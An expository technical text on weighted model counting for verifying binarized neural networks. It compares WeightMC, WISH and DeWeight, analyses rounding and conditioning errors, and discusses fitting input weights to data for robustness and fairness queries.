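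The algorithm also needs $r$ because it never searches for the heaviest solution. It uses $r$ times the lightest weight found so far as an upper bound on $w_{\max}$. The weights of $k$ solutions sum to at least $k$ times the lightest, so their scaled sum (the sum divided by this bound) is at least $k/r$ and exceeds the pivot once $k$ is greater than $r \cdot \text{pivot}$. Each cell therefore takes at most $r \cdot \text{pivot} + 1$ calls to the SAT solver, which is why the running time depends linearly on $r$. With a pivot of 46, the limit is 47 calls at $r = 1$, 139 at $r = 3$ and 46,001 at $r = 1{,}000$. The running time is polynomial in the other parameters (formula size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$) if each SAT call counts as one step.

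### Experiments with almost equal weights

Chakraborty and colleagues tested WeightMC on formulas from circuits, program analysis, planning and probabilistic networks. They set the tilt bound to 3, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. They compared it with the SDD package, which computes the exact weighted count by compiling the formula into a decision diagram. Each run had a limit of 20 hours and 4 GB of memory. The table shows selected results.

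| Formula | Variables | WeightMC (seconds) | SDD (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| or-50 | 100 | 15 | 0.38 |
| or-70 | 140 | 771 | 0.83 |
| s953a_3_2 | 515 | 11,978 | 356 |
| s1196a_15_7 | 777 | 3,087 | 2,275 |
| Squaring7 | 1,628 | 39,367 | out of memory |
| Sort | 12,125 | 19,303 | timeout |
| TreeMax | 24,859 | 34 | timeout |
| LLReverse | 63,797 | 1,496 | out of memory |

SDD was generally faster on small formulas, and WeightMC was faster on every formula with more than 1,000 variables. Chakraborty and colleagues could check WeightMC's estimates on the formulas where SDD finished. All were within the tolerance, with an overall relative error of 0.036, so WeightMC, like ApproxMC, was far more accurate than it guarantees. In the conference version, they repeat the experiments with a tilt bound of 5 and find the same pattern. They also vary the bound from 1 to 15, and the running time grows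 roughly linearly with it.

These results support the claim that the algorithm scales with the number of variables, but the weights were close to uniform. To keep the tilt at or below $r$, the experimenters picked $m$ variables at random, where $m$ is the larger of 15 and one percent of all variables. They gave each of these a weight $w$ with $(w/(1-w))^m = r$ and left the others unweighted. For $r = 3$ and $m = 15$, this gives $w = 0.518$, so each of the fifteen variables was true with probability 51.8 percent instead of 50. In the largest formula, 638 variables had a weight of about 0.5004.

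### Network inputs

The case for expecting a small tilt comes from probabilistic inference, where each solution is a state of the world that agrees with some evidence, and its weight is the probability of that state. A large tilt would mean that two states fit the same evidence although one is far more likely than the other. Chakraborty and colleagues consider this unlikely in many applications, because the probabilities often come from experts' rough estimates.

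The assumption of a small tilt is hard to defend for the inputs of an image classifier. A handwritten 3 should be overwhelmingly more probable than static, and that difference is the reason to weight the inputs. A small tilt would also give the weights little effect. If the weights over the whole input space have a tilt of $r$, the least likely input has at most the average probability $2^{-n}$, so no input can have more than $r/2^n$. The probability of a violation is then at most $r$ times the violation fraction and, similarly, at least $1/r$ times. At $r = 3$, weighting could change the answer by a factor of 3 at most. The widest gap in Baluta and colleagues' trojan results was a factor of about 400, so any weighting that closes it must have a tilt of at least about 400.

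Literal weights produce a large tilt quickly. If each of $n$ bits is 1 with probability 2/3, the most likely input is all ones and the least likely is all zeros, so the bound on the tilt is

$$\frac{(2/3)^n}{(1/3)^n} = 2^n.$$

In *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality*, Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020) considered WeightMC for the 1,056 formulas from NPAQ but rejected it because the bound $r$ was too large. The formulas have between 66 and 100 input bits, and $r$ was always at least $2^{66}$, or about $7 \times 10^{19}$. The limit of $46r + 1$ solutions per cell is then larger than the number of inputs, so it no longer prevents WeightMC from listing the whole violation set.

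However, this bound depends only on the literal weights, not on what the formula requires of the input, so it is far too pessimistic for the 960 robustness formulas. Their solutions are images within five pixel flips of a test image, so any two of them differ by at most ten in their number of lit pixels. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, one can be at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as probable as the other. A cell could then take up to 47,105 SAT calls on formulas with around 100,000 variables, which may still be too slow but is far below $2^{100}$. The advantage disappears with more lopsided weights. If lit pixels have a probability of 0.9, the same argument gives a ratio of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, which is 44 times the number of images within five flips. Running the network on all of those images would then take less computation. The argument doesn't help with the trojan formulas, because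 they don't confine the image to a small neighbourhood of any fixed image.

Tilt is also a crude measure of how unevenly the weight is spread. On 66 bits with weights of 2/3, the heaviest input outweighs the lightest by a factor of $2^{66}$, but inputs near either extreme are rare. If the variance calculation above uses the actual weights instead of the bound of 1 on each scaled weight, it shows that cells of about 24,000 inputs would suffice for a set as large as the whole input space. WeightMC can't safely use such small cells because nobody knows in advance how the weight is spread within the violation set. The set might contain one very heavy input and many light ones, as in the example with a million and one inputs.

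### Splitting the inputs into weight bands

Chakraborty and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed a second algorithm, PartitionedWeightMC. It splits the solutions into bands according to weight. Band $j$ contains the solutions with

$$\frac{H}{2^j} < w(x) \le \frac{H}{2^{j-1}},$$

where $H$ is an upper bound on the largest weight. No solution in a band weighs more than twice as much as another, so WeightMC can count each band with $r = 2$, and the sum of the results is the weighted count. If $L$ is a lower bound on the smallest weight, $\lceil \log_2(H/L) \rceil + 1$ bands are enough. The dependence on the tilt bound is now logarithmic instead of linear.

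For 100 bits with weights of 2/3, this gives 101 bands. To keep the total error probability at $\delta = 0.2$, each band may fail with probability at most $0.2/101$, which raises the number of rounds per band from 137 to 370. The total is 37,370 rounds, with at most 93 solutions to list in each cell. The relative error doesn't grow, because a sum of positive terms that are each within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ is also within that factor. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 318 bands. This is a lot of work, but it no longer grows exponentially with the number of bits.

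In exchange, the weight function can't be a black box, because the formula has to state that an input belongs to a given band. For literal weights this is possible after taking logarithms. If bit $i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$, then

$$\ln w(x) = \sum_i \ln(1-p_i) + \sum_i x_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

and a band is the set of inputs for which this sum lies between two numbers. Such a limit on a weighted sum of bits is a *pseudo-Boolean constraint*. A binarized neuron's threshold is another example, with coefficients of $+1$ and $-1$. If every bit has the same weight, a band is a Hamming shell around the most likely input.

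The algorithm therefore needs a solver that handles pseudo-Boolean and XOR constraints together. Both could be converted to clauses, but Soos, Gocht and Meel note that modern SAT solvers perform poorly on XOR constraints in that form, although Gaussian elimination efficiently solves a system of XOR constraints alone. WeightMC relied on CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver with dedicated XOR handling. The pseudo-Boolean solvers available in 2014 lacked this feature, so Chakraborty and colleagues published PartitionedWeightMC with proofs but no experiments.

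Seven years later, Yang and Meel (2021) presented the missing solver, LinPB, in *Engineering an Efficient PB-XOR Solver*. It accepts both types of constraint, and they named the verification of binarized networks as their motivation. They put LinPB inside ApproxMC to make ApproxMCPB, which solved 912 of 1,076 benchmarks, against 802 for the version based on CryptoMiniSat. But ApproxMCPB is an unweighted counter, as is the faster one that Yang and colleagues built later. Its results show that combining the two types of constraint is workable, but give little indication of how 101 bands with 370 rounds each would perform on a network formula.

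There is also some evidence against optimism. De Colnet and Meel, in *Dual Hashing-based Algorithms for Discrete Integration*, studied a related method that likewise reduces weighted counting to a series of unweighted counts with pseudo-Boolean constraints on the weight. Dudek and colleagues describe this method as scaling poorly in practice, but they wrote a year before LinPB appeared, so their verdict may partly reflect the solvers of the time.

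### WISH: searching for the heaviest input

Another algorithm, WISH (Weighted-Integrals-And-Sums-By-Hashing), avoids the tilt. Ermon, Gomes and colleagues introduced it in *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality* (2013). It uses the same random XOR constraints but looks for the heaviest solution in each cell instead of listing the solutions.

Imagine all $2^n$ inputs sorted from heaviest to lightest, with a weight of zero for those outside the violation set. Let $b_i$ be the weight of the input in position $2^i$, so that $b_0$ is the largest weight, $b_1$ the second largest, $b_2$ the fourth largest and so on. The $2^i$ inputs after position $2^i$, up to position $2^{i+1}$, each weigh between $b_{i+1}$ and $b_i$. Hence

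$$b_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} 2^i\, b_{i+1} \;\le\; w(V) \;\le\; b_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} 2^i\, b_i,$$

and the upper bound is never more than twice the lower one. For the majority neuron with weights of 2/3, $b_0 = 4/27$, $b_1 = 2/27$ and the rest are zero. The bounds are then 6/27 and 12/27, and the true value is 6/27. So $n+1$ numbers are enough to pin down a sum of $2^n$ terms to within a factor of 2, however unequal the terms are.

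To estimate $b_i$, WISH adds $i$ random XOR constraints, which each input survives with probability $1/2^i$. Among the $2^i$ heaviest inputs, about one is likely to survive, so the heaviest survivor should have a weight near $b_i$. WISH repeats the search for the heaviest survivor with new constraints and takes the median weight. The medians only approximate the $b_i$, and the final estimate is within a factor of 16 of $w(V)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

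Ermon and colleagues note that when the sum is sliced by weight, as in PartitionedWeightMC, the number of slices grows with the logarithm of the weight range, whereas WISH always has $n+1$ levels. With literal weights, WISH's advantage can vanish because the logarithm of the tilt bound grows in proportion to $n$. For 100 bits with weights of 2/3, PartitionedWeightMC needs 101 slices and WISH needs 101 levels.

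The factor of 16 is a serious weakness for verification, because the estimate for a true violation probability of 1 percent could be anywhere between 0.06 and 16 percent. A user can tighten this by counting several independent copies of the formula at once. With five copies, the weighted count is $w(V)^5$, and the fifth root of an estimate within a factor of 16 is within a factor of 1.74. But five copies of a network with 100 input bits have 500 input bits in total. Even without copies, the theorem's constants require 1,765 repetitions at each level for $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.2$, or about 178,000 searches in total.

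Each search is also harder than a SAT call, because finding a formula's heaviest solution is a MaxSAT problem and the solver must prove that no heavier solution exists. Chakraborty and colleagues note that, in practice, WISH's developers cut the searches short with timeouts and relaxations, which leaves the resulting bounds with no guaranteed accuracy. They wanted to compare WeightMC with WISH directly but had no working version of WISH. Dudek and colleagues ran WISH with the MaxSAT solver MaxHS on weighted versions of the NPAQ formulas, and it solved none of them within eight hours each. They attribute the poor scaling of WISH-style methods to the general lack of MaxSAT solvers with built-in XOR support.

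Later work has eased both problems somewhat. *Towards Efficient Discrete Integration via Adaptive Quantile Queries* (2019) describes AdaWISH, which keeps a constant-factor guarantee and avoids most of the searches by choosing adaptively which $b_i$ to estimate. *Gaussian Elimination meets Maximum Satisfiability* (Soos and Meel, 2021) presents GaussMaxHS, a MaxSAT solver with native XOR support. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, it solved 6,120 of 9,628 benchmarks from spin-glass physics and network reliability, about 12 percent more than the 5,473 that MaxHS solved. That improvement is much smaller than going from zero solved neural-network formulas to several hundred.

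## Rewriting weights as extra Boolean variables

WeightMC and WISH both build the weights into the counting algorithm. The alternative is to keep an unweighted counter and change the formula so that likely inputs have more solutions than unlikely ones. If an input with probability 4/27 has four solutions and an input with probability 2/27 has two, the unweighted count divided by 27 gives their combined probability. The extra solutions come from new variables, and the designer decides how many settings of these variables each input allows. An auxiliary variable that an encoding leaves free by accident also adds solutions, but it makes the count wrong.

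### A formula with exactly k solutions

*From Weighted to Unweighted Model Counting* (Chakraborty, Fried and colleagues, 2015) bases this method on *chain formulas*. A chain formula $\varphi_{k,m}$ over $m$ new variables $a_1, \dots, a_m$ has exactly $k$ solutions, where $k$ can be any whole number from 1 to $2^m - 1$. Writing $k$ as a binary number with $m$ digits gives one digit for each variable, in order. Each variable is joined to the rest of the chain by "or" if its digit is 1 and by "and" if its digit is 0. The chain ends at the variable that matches the last 1.

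For $k = 5$ and $m = 4$, the digits are 0101 and the formula is

$$a_1 \wedge (a_2 \vee (a_3 \wedge a_4)).$$

Here $a_1$ must be true. If $a_2$ is also true, the other two variables are free, which gives four solutions. If $a_2$ is false, both of the others must be true, which gives a fifth.

The general proof adds one digit at a time. Suppose the part of the chain after $a_1$ has $k'$ solutions. If the first digit is 0, then $k = k'$, because the "and" forces $a_1$ to be true and leaves $k'$ solutions. If the first digit is 1, then $k = 2^{m-1} + k'$, because the "or" allows all $2^{m-1}$ settings of the other variables when $a_1$ is true and $k'$ of them when it is false. Each zero at the end of the number corresponds to a variable that doesn't appear in the chain, and each such variable doubles the count.

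If we read the values of $a_1, \dots, a_m$ as the digits of a binary number $X$, a chain formula holds exactly when $X \ge 2^m - k$. In conjunctive normal form, the formula takes at most $m$ clauses.

### Weights k/2^m

Suppose an input bit $x$ is 1 with probability $k/2^m$. The 2015 method adds the condition

$$x \iff \varphi_{k,m}.$$

If $x$ is 1, the chain must hold, which it does for $k$ settings of the new variables. If $x$ is 0, the chain must fail, which leaves $2^m - k$ settings. Every input bit has its own new variables, so the counts for the individual bits multiply, and each input has a number of solutions proportional to its weight. If bit $i$ has $m_i$ new variables, the weighted count is the number of solutions of the new formula divided by $2^{m_1 + \dots + m_n}$.

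Chakraborty and colleagues tried this with exact counters on problems from areas such as probabilistic inference, circuits and program synthesis. SDD, the exact weighted counter that was also compared with WeightMC, failed on 30 of the 79 problems that at least one tool solved within five hours. On the rewritten versions of the same 79, the unweighted counter sharpSAT failed on two and another, DSharp, failed on 11. The experimenters had rounded the weights to at most seven binary digits.

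They also proved that the method uses close to the fewest variables possible. Any reduction that divides by the same power of two can save at most two variables per weighted bit, plus one. For approximate counters, they warned that extra variables are known to hurt methods based on XOR constraints.

### DeWeight: one chain for true and one for false

Fractions with a power of two in the denominator are called *dyadic*. A weight of 1/3 isn't dyadic, so the 2015 method has to round it. Dudek and colleagues removed this restriction in a tool called DeWeight. If $x$ is 1 with probability $p/q$, DeWeight adds

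$$(x \Rightarrow \varphi_{p,m}) \wedge (\neg x \Rightarrow \varphi_{q-p,m}).$$

When $x$ is 1, only the first chain matters, and the new variables have $p$ permitted settings. When $x$ is 0, only the second matters, and they have $q - p$. Since $x$ is never both, the two chains can share the same variables, and it is enough to have

$$m = \lceil \max(\log_2 p, \log_2(q-p)) \rceil.$$

If $p$ or $q-p$ equals $2^m$, every setting is permitted and that half of the condition disappears.

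Let $F$ be the original formula and $\hat F$ the formula with these conditions for every input bit. The central lemma is that

$$W(F) = \frac{|\hat F|}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n},$$

where $W(F)$ is the weighted count of $F$, $|\hat F|$ is the number of solutions of $\hat F$ and $q_i$ is the denominator for bit $i$. Since the denominator is a known constant, an (ε, δ) estimate of $|\hat F|$ gives an (ε, δ) estimate of $W(F)$. With ApproxMC as the counter, the number of SAT calls is at most proportional to

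$$\frac{\log(n + m_1 + \dots + m_n)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The tilt, which makes WeightMC slow, doesn't appear in this bound. Very heavy inputs are a problem for WeightMC because each one's whole weight falls into a single cell. In the rewritten formula, such an input has many solutions of equal weight, and the XOR constraints scatter them over many cells. This works only if the constraints also cover the new variables, so Dudek and colleagues, in the appendix to the full version, define the sampling set as the input bits and all the chain variables. If the set contained only the input bits, all the solutions for one input would count as one, and the result would again be $|V|$.

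### The majority vote with weights of 1/3

In the majority example, the property fails on the inputs 011 and 100. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 1/3. Then $p = 1$, $q - p = 2$ and $m = 1$, so each bit $x_i$ needs one new variable $a_i$. The first chain permits only $a_i = 1$, and the second permits both values. The whole rewriting consists of one condition for each of the three bits: if $x_i$ is 1, then $a_i$ is 1.

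For the input 011, $a_2$ and $a_3$ must be 1 and $a_1$ is free, so there are two solutions. For 100, $a_1$ must be 1 and the other two are free, so there are four. The new formula has six solutions in total, and the probability of a violation is

$$\frac{6}{3 \cdot 3 \cdot 3} = \frac{6}{27} = \frac{2}{9},$$

or about 22 percent. Weighting the two inputs directly gives the same result, because 011 has probability $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac{2}{27}$ and 100 has probability $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac{4}{27}$.

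The dyadic method with two new variables per bit would round 1/3 to 1/4. The two inputs would then have three and nine solutions, and the answer would be 12/64, or 18.75 percent. The error is modest with three bits.

### Weights on constraints

Literal weights on the input bits treat them as independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also described a version that attaches weights to constraints, and these weights can express dependence between bits. For a constraint $G$ with weight $k/2^m$, they add the condition $G \Rightarrow \varphi_{k,m}$. An input that satisfies $G$ then has $k$ allowed settings of the new variables, and any other input has all $2^m$.

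In the majority example, let $G$ be "$x_2$ and $x_3$ differ", with a weight of 1/2. This takes one new variable, which must be 1 whenever the two bits differ. The four inputs on which they agree have two solutions each, and the other four have one each, for a total of 12. Both violating inputs have two solutions, so the probability of a violation is 4/12, or 33 percent, compared with 25 percent under the uniform distribution. A similar constraint for each pair of neighbouring pixels would favour images with connected strokes over static.

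The drawback is that the denominator is no longer a simple product. The 12 is a count of solutions over all inputs, and with 100 pixels a user may have to estimate this count too. Dudek and colleagues used only literal weights in their experiments.

### Results on the NPAQ formulas

Dudek and colleagues tested DeWeight on the 1,056 formulas from NPAQ. They kept NPAQ's $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$ and allowed eight hours and 4 GB of memory per formula. They first discarded the 126 formulas that ApproxMC found to be unsatisfiable, which left 930. An unsatisfiable formula has probability 0 whatever the weights.

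In the first experiment, every input bit was 1 with probability 2/3. DeWeight needs only one new variable per bit for this weight, which the paper describes as its best case. In the second, the probability for each bit was drawn at random from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The dyadic method was run on the same formulas, with the weights rounded to two or three binary digits.

| Weights | Method | New variables per input bit | Formulas solved (of 930) |
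|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for every bit | DeWeight | 1 | 622 |
| 2/3 for every bit | Dyadic, rounded to 3/4 | 2 | 489 |
| 2/3 for every bit | Dyadic, three digits | 3 | 0 |
| Random, one decimal | DeWeight | 2.44 on average | 394 |
| Random, one decimal | Dyadic, up to three digits | 2.11 on average | 108 |

The counter GANAK, which returns the exact weighted count with high probability, solved none of the formulas in either experiment, and neither did WISH. The dyadic method solved only one formula that DeWeight didn't, in the first experiment. The rewriting itself never took more than four seconds.

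DeWeight solved 67 percent of the formulas with the simplest non-uniform weights and 42 percent of those with one-decimal weights. NPAQ had solved 97 percent of the unweighted formulas, but with a 24-hour time limit, so the results are only roughly comparable.

The number of new variables can't be the only thing that makes a formula hard. In the second experiment, the dyadic method added fewer variables than DeWeight and still solved far fewer formulas. Dudek and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that DeWeight's chains may be easier for ApproxMC. They point out that ApproxMC spends more than 99 percent of its time in SAT calls, and that how SAT solvers behave on formulas with XOR constraints is poorly understood.

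Neither set of weights came from data. If every pixel is lit with probability 2/3, a typical image has about 67 lit pixels scattered at random, which is no closer to a handwritten digit than uniform noise. A census record whose bits are set this way is equally artificial. The experiments show that the computation is feasible, but the resulting probabilities are not useful for judging how the networks behave in practice.

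One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Dudek and colleagues similarly asked why the weights weren't drawn uniformly from the whole interval between 0 and 1, since weights are often learned from data. The reviewer called the results impressive but felt that Dudek and colleagues had chosen the setting in a way that ruled out every competitor except the dyadic method. This is a fair criticism of the speed comparison. Arbitrary real weights would also have been much harder for DeWeight, since the computation it needs depends on how many digits the weights have.

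### How rounding errors multiply

In the first experiment, the dyadic method replaces 2/3 with 3/4, which looks harmless. The probability of a 1 becomes too large by a factor of 9/8. The probability of a 0 drops from 1/3 to 1/4 and is too small by a factor of 4/3. These factors multiply over the bits of an input. The worst case is the input with only zeros, whose probability on $n$ bits is too small by a factor of $(4/3)^n$. The shortest inputs in the benchmark have 66 bits, and

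$$\left(\tfrac43\right)^{66} \approx 1.76 \times 10^8.$$

This is the minimum rounding error that Dudek and colleagues report for the dyadic method. After adding the counter's own tolerance, the guarantee is no better than $\varepsilon = 3.17 \times 10^8$. For 100 pixels, the worst-case factor is about $3 \times 10^{12}$. Three binary digits would have allowed 5/8 instead of 3/4 and reduced the factor on 66 bits to about 2,400. However, the method timed out on every formula with three digits.

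These are bounds, and the actual error depends on which inputs are in the violation set. A typical draw from the 2/3 distribution on 66 bits has 44 ones and 22 zeros. For such a draw, the two kinds of error mostly cancel, and the rounded probability is too small by a factor of only about 3. A digit image with 20 lit pixels out of 100 is very different from a typical draw, and its rounded probability is too small by a factor of about 900 million. Errors on the scale of the bound are therefore realistic for the robustness formulas, whose solutions all lie close to one test image.

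### Joint and conditional probabilities

The estimated probabilities in these experiments are extremely small, and the scale of the published plot reaches down to $10^{-50}$ for the first experiment and $10^{-40}$ for the second. An image satisfies a robustness formula if it lies within a few pixel flips of a test image and the network gives it the wrong label. The weighted count is the probability that both happen at once, $D(V \cap R)$, where $R$ is the Hamming ball or shell around the test image. This probability is small almost entirely because an image drawn from $D$ is so unlikely to lie in $R$, so the small values don't mean that the networks are safe.

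Suppose a test image has 20 lit pixels, and each pixel of a random image is lit with probability 2/3. The probability that the random image lands in the shell of images exactly five flips from the test image is about $2 \times 10^{-33}$. A network that mislabelled every image in this shell would have a weighted count of only $2 \times 10^{-33}$, even though its failure rate near the test image, the conditional probability $D(V \cap R)/D(R)$, would be 1.

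For independent bits, nobody needs a counter to find the denominator. Let $f_i$ be the probability that pixel $i$ differs from the test image, and let $P(i,j)$ be the probability that exactly $j$ of the first $i$ pixels differ. Then

$$P(i,j) = (1-f_i)\,P(i-1,j) + f_i\,P(i-1,j-1),$$

which takes about 600 small steps for 100 pixels and up to five flips. Dividing by this exact number preserves the (ε, δ) guarantee.

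Conditioning would also cancel much of the dyadic rounding error. All the images in a five-flip ball have nearly the same number of lit pixels, so rounding changes their probabilities by similar factors, which differ from one another by a ratio of at most $(3/2)^{10} \approx 58$. The conditional probability can therefore be wrong by at most this ratio, although the joint probability may be wrong by a factor of hundreds of millions.

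The denominator sometimes has no simple formula, for example when the weights are attached to constraints or when another network defines the region. A user then has to divide one estimate by another, which squares the error factor, as it does for unweighted counts. Each estimate fails with probability at most $\delta$, so by the union bound the probability that at least one fails is at most $2\delta$.

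At $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the ratio is within a factor of 3.24 of its true value, with a failure probability of up to 40 percent. To get within a factor of 1.8 with 80 percent confidence, each count needs $\varepsilon \approx 0.34$ and $\delta = 0.1$. By the formula of Tan and colleagues, that raises ApproxMC's threshold from about 72 solutions per cell to about 190.

### The cost of more pixels and more decimals

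Dudek and colleagues describe two limits of their method. ApproxMC restricts it to problems with about 100 sampling variables before the rewriting, which is enough for a 10 × 10 image but not for an original 784-pixel MNIST image. The weights must also be short, for example with at most three decimal places. The experiments tested only one decimal place, so three is optimistic. A weight of 0.001 requires ten new variables, so 100 pixels with such weights would require 1,000.

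The new variables also make the XOR constraints longer, because a random constraint includes each variable in the sampling set with probability 1/2. For a digit image, a constraint contains on average 50 variables without weights, 100 with weights of 2/3, and about 172 with random one-decimal weights. The 2015 paper warned about this problem, which probably explains part of the drop from 622 solved formulas to 394.

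If the exact weights need too many variables, the user can round them, and DeWeight's two chains allow closer approximations than the dyadic method. With $m$ new variables, DeWeight can represent every fraction $a/b$ where both $a$ and $b-a$ are at most $2^m$. Dudek and colleagues' algorithm finds the nearest such fraction using *Farey sequences*, which list all fractions with denominators up to a given limit in order of size.

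The algorithm starts with 0/1 and 1/1 as lower and upper limits. At each step it adds the two numerators and the two denominators to get a fraction between the limits, which then replaces the limit on its side of the target. It stops when the next fraction would need too many variables and returns the nearer of the two limits. For a target of 4/25, or 0.16, and three new variables, the upper limit moves through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 to 1/6. The next fraction, 1/7, is below the target and becomes the lower limit. The fraction after that, 2/13, would need too many variables because $13 - 2 = 11$ is greater than 8. The algorithm therefore returns 1/6, or 0.167. The nearest dyadic fraction with three digits is 1/8, or 0.125.

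Across 100 pixels with this weight, rounding to 1/6 can change the probability of an image by a factor of up to about 59, and rounding to 1/8 can change it by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{10}$. Even with the better method, therefore, the original guarantee no longer holds unless the user adds the rounding error to the tolerance.

The algorithm handles rare events badly because it minimises the absolute difference between the fractions. Suppose a corner pixel is lit in one image out of 1,000 and the user allows three new variables. The final limits are 0/1 and 1/9, so the algorithm rounds 1/1,000 to 0, the nearer limit. Every image with that pixel lit would then have probability 0, and the count would ignore any violations among them. The DeWeight experiments didn't use this rounding step, so its effect on real formulas is unknown.

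### Newer counters

The rewriting might also work with ApproxMC-BNN, the 2025 counter that Yang and colleagues built to handle neuron thresholds directly. Its input format allows ordinary clauses alongside the neuron constraints, and chain formulas are easy to write as clauses. For weights of 2/3, the rewriting adds only one two-literal clause per pixel. ApproxMC-BNN should therefore accept the rewritten formula without any changes to the counter.

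The guarantee should also carry over, because Yang and colleagues' theorem covers any combination of clauses and neuron constraints. Dividing the result by the product of the $q_i$ then gives an (ε, δ) estimate of the weighted count. They also built a formally verified checker for the counter's results. Within the time limit, it confirmed 827 of the 832 robustness counts that the certificate-producing version of the counter completed. A weighted estimate could in principle be certified in the same way.

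It is not known whether this would be fast. Yang and colleagues tested only unweighted counts, and the longer XOR constraints would slow their counter too. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of ApproxMC-BNN on weighted network formulas.

Yang and colleagues' unweighted results give a reason to repeat the 2020 comparison. GANAK solved none of the weighted formulas in eight hours, but with the same memory limit it solved 424 of their 960 unweighted robustness formulas within 5,000 seconds. The weights may account for the difference, but so may a newer version of the program or a different encoding of the networks. *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (Soos and Meel, 2025) presented a successor, Ganak2, which solved 1,121 of 1,600 problems from past model counting competitions within an hour each, while the previous best method solved 1,032. Soos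 and Meel mention neural network verification as an application, but these totals don't show how Ganak2 would perform on weighted network formulas.

Other recent work addresses weighted counting but does not settle the question for networks. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) defines projected weighted counting, which is the task for a network formula with weighted input bits. *Extending CDCL-based Model Enumeration with Weights* (2026) adds weights to a method that lists solutions using the search procedure of modern SAT solvers. Listing could suit a small Hamming ball, but the trojan formulas can have up to $2^{96}$ solutions, too many to list. Rewriting is still the recommended approach for ApproxMC. According to the manual reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ApproxMC6*, users should preprocess a weighted formula before running the counter.

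## Weights fitted to data

The weights in the DeWeight experiments were either the same for every bit or random. To estimate how often a network fails on real inputs, a user has to fit a distribution to data and express it in a form that a counter accepts. The options range from one frequency per bit to a second neural network that generates inputs.

### One frequency per bit

The simplest method gives each input bit a weight equal to the share of records in which that bit is 1. Among all product distributions, the one with these weights makes the data most probable. Computing the weights takes one pass over the dataset. DeWeight then adds a few new variables per bit, and their number depends on the precision of the frequencies.

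Treating the input bits as independent can give the wrong violation probability, as the majority neuron shows. The property that the output equals the first bit fails on 011 and 100. It therefore never fails in a dataset split evenly between 000 and 111, and always fails in one split evenly between 011 and 100. In both datasets, every bit is 1 in exactly half of the records, so the weights are 1/2 and the weighted count gives 25 percent. Mixing the two datasets can produce any violation probability from 0 to 1 without changing the bit frequencies.

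Images have the same problem. Suppose each image in a set has 100 pixels and shows a vertical stroke ten pixels long, on the left in half of the images and on the right in the rest. Each of the 20 pixels in the two strokes is then on in half of the images. Under the product distribution, these pixels form one of the two strokes with probability $2/2^{20}$, or about two in a million, and nearly all the weight falls on images of scattered dots.

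Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when at least eight of the ten left-hand pixels are lit. It outputs 1 on half of the real images but on only 5.5 percent of draws from the product distribution. The average number of lit pixels on the left is five in both cases, but in the real images the number is always 0 or 10, while independent pixels seldom give a number far from 5.

Frequencies of 0 cause a different error. If a pixel is dark in all 60,000 training images, its weight is 0, which has the same effect as rounding a small weight to 0. A common remedy is to add one imaginary image with the pixel lit and one with it dark, which gives a weight of 1/60,002. Encoding this weight with DeWeight takes 16 new variables for that pixel.

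### Ruling out impossible inputs

A constraint can exclude inputs that never occur, though this adds some clauses. The remaining inputs keep their relative weights, so the constraint doesn't reflect how common each one is. In both majority datasets above, for example, $x_2$ always equals $x_3$. Adding this as a constraint leaves four inputs, two of which violate the property. The uniform answer rises from 25 to 50 percent for both datasets, although the true values are still 0 and 100 percent.

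Some constraints are necessary because of how the input format stores categories. For example, NPAQ excludes the three unused codes for race. Baluta and colleagues treat the other attributes the same way. Their published counts and percentages imply that about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ valid records remain, or 23 percent of the $2^{66}$ bit patterns.

Bit frequencies work badly as weights for categories encoded in binary. Suppose five race categories have the codes 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, and that 80 percent of people belong to the first and 5 percent to each of the others. From left to right, the three bits then equal 1 in 5 percent, 10 percent and 10 percent of the records. If a user takes these frequencies as weights and excludes the unused codes, category 011 gets about 1 percent of the probability instead of 5, while 001 and 010 get about 9 percent each.

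DeWeight's idea of giving likely inputs more solutions can correct this. The true shares are in the ratio 16 : 1 : 1 : 1 : 1. The user adds four new variables and requires all of them to be 1 unless the code is 000. Code 000 then has 16 solutions and every other valid code has one, so each category's share of the 20 solutions equals its true share. All five categories can use the same four variables because a record belongs to only one category.

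### Counted records that could not exist

NPAQ's constraints cover one attribute at a time, but its fairness queries also depend on how attributes combine. The queries compare pairs of records that differ only in marital status, gender or race. Each cell below gives the percentages of pairs for which the predicted income stays the same, rises from low to high, and falls from high to low when the attribute changes as shown.

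| Change | ARCH1 | ARCH2 | ARCH3 | ARCH4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married → divorced | 89.22 / 0.00 / 10.78 | 76.59 / 4.09 / 20.07 | 72.50 / 4.37 / 21.93 | 81.79 / 3.81 / 13.75 |
| Female → male | 89.17 / 9.13 / 2.07 | 74.94 / 18.69 / 6.58 | 80.04 / 9.34 / 12.11 | 83.86 / 5.84 / 10.19 |
| White → black | 84.87 / 5.57 / 9.16 | 79.82 / 14.34 / 8.63 | 78.23 / 6.24 / 18.58 | 82.21 / 5.84 / 10.35 |

On average, the prediction changes for about 19 percent of the pairs, and Baluta and colleagues conclude that the sensitive attributes significantly influence most of the networks. For marital status, they describe the main change as a rise from low to high. However, their raw counts of such rises for ARCH2 match the 4.09 percent in the table, so they seem to have reversed the direction in the text.

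Many of these pairs contain a record that could not belong to anyone. The marital-status query changes "married" to "divorced" but keeps the family role the same, so every pair whose role is husband or wife includes a divorced husband or a divorced wife. Family role has six values, so these pairs make up a third of the total under the uniform distribution.

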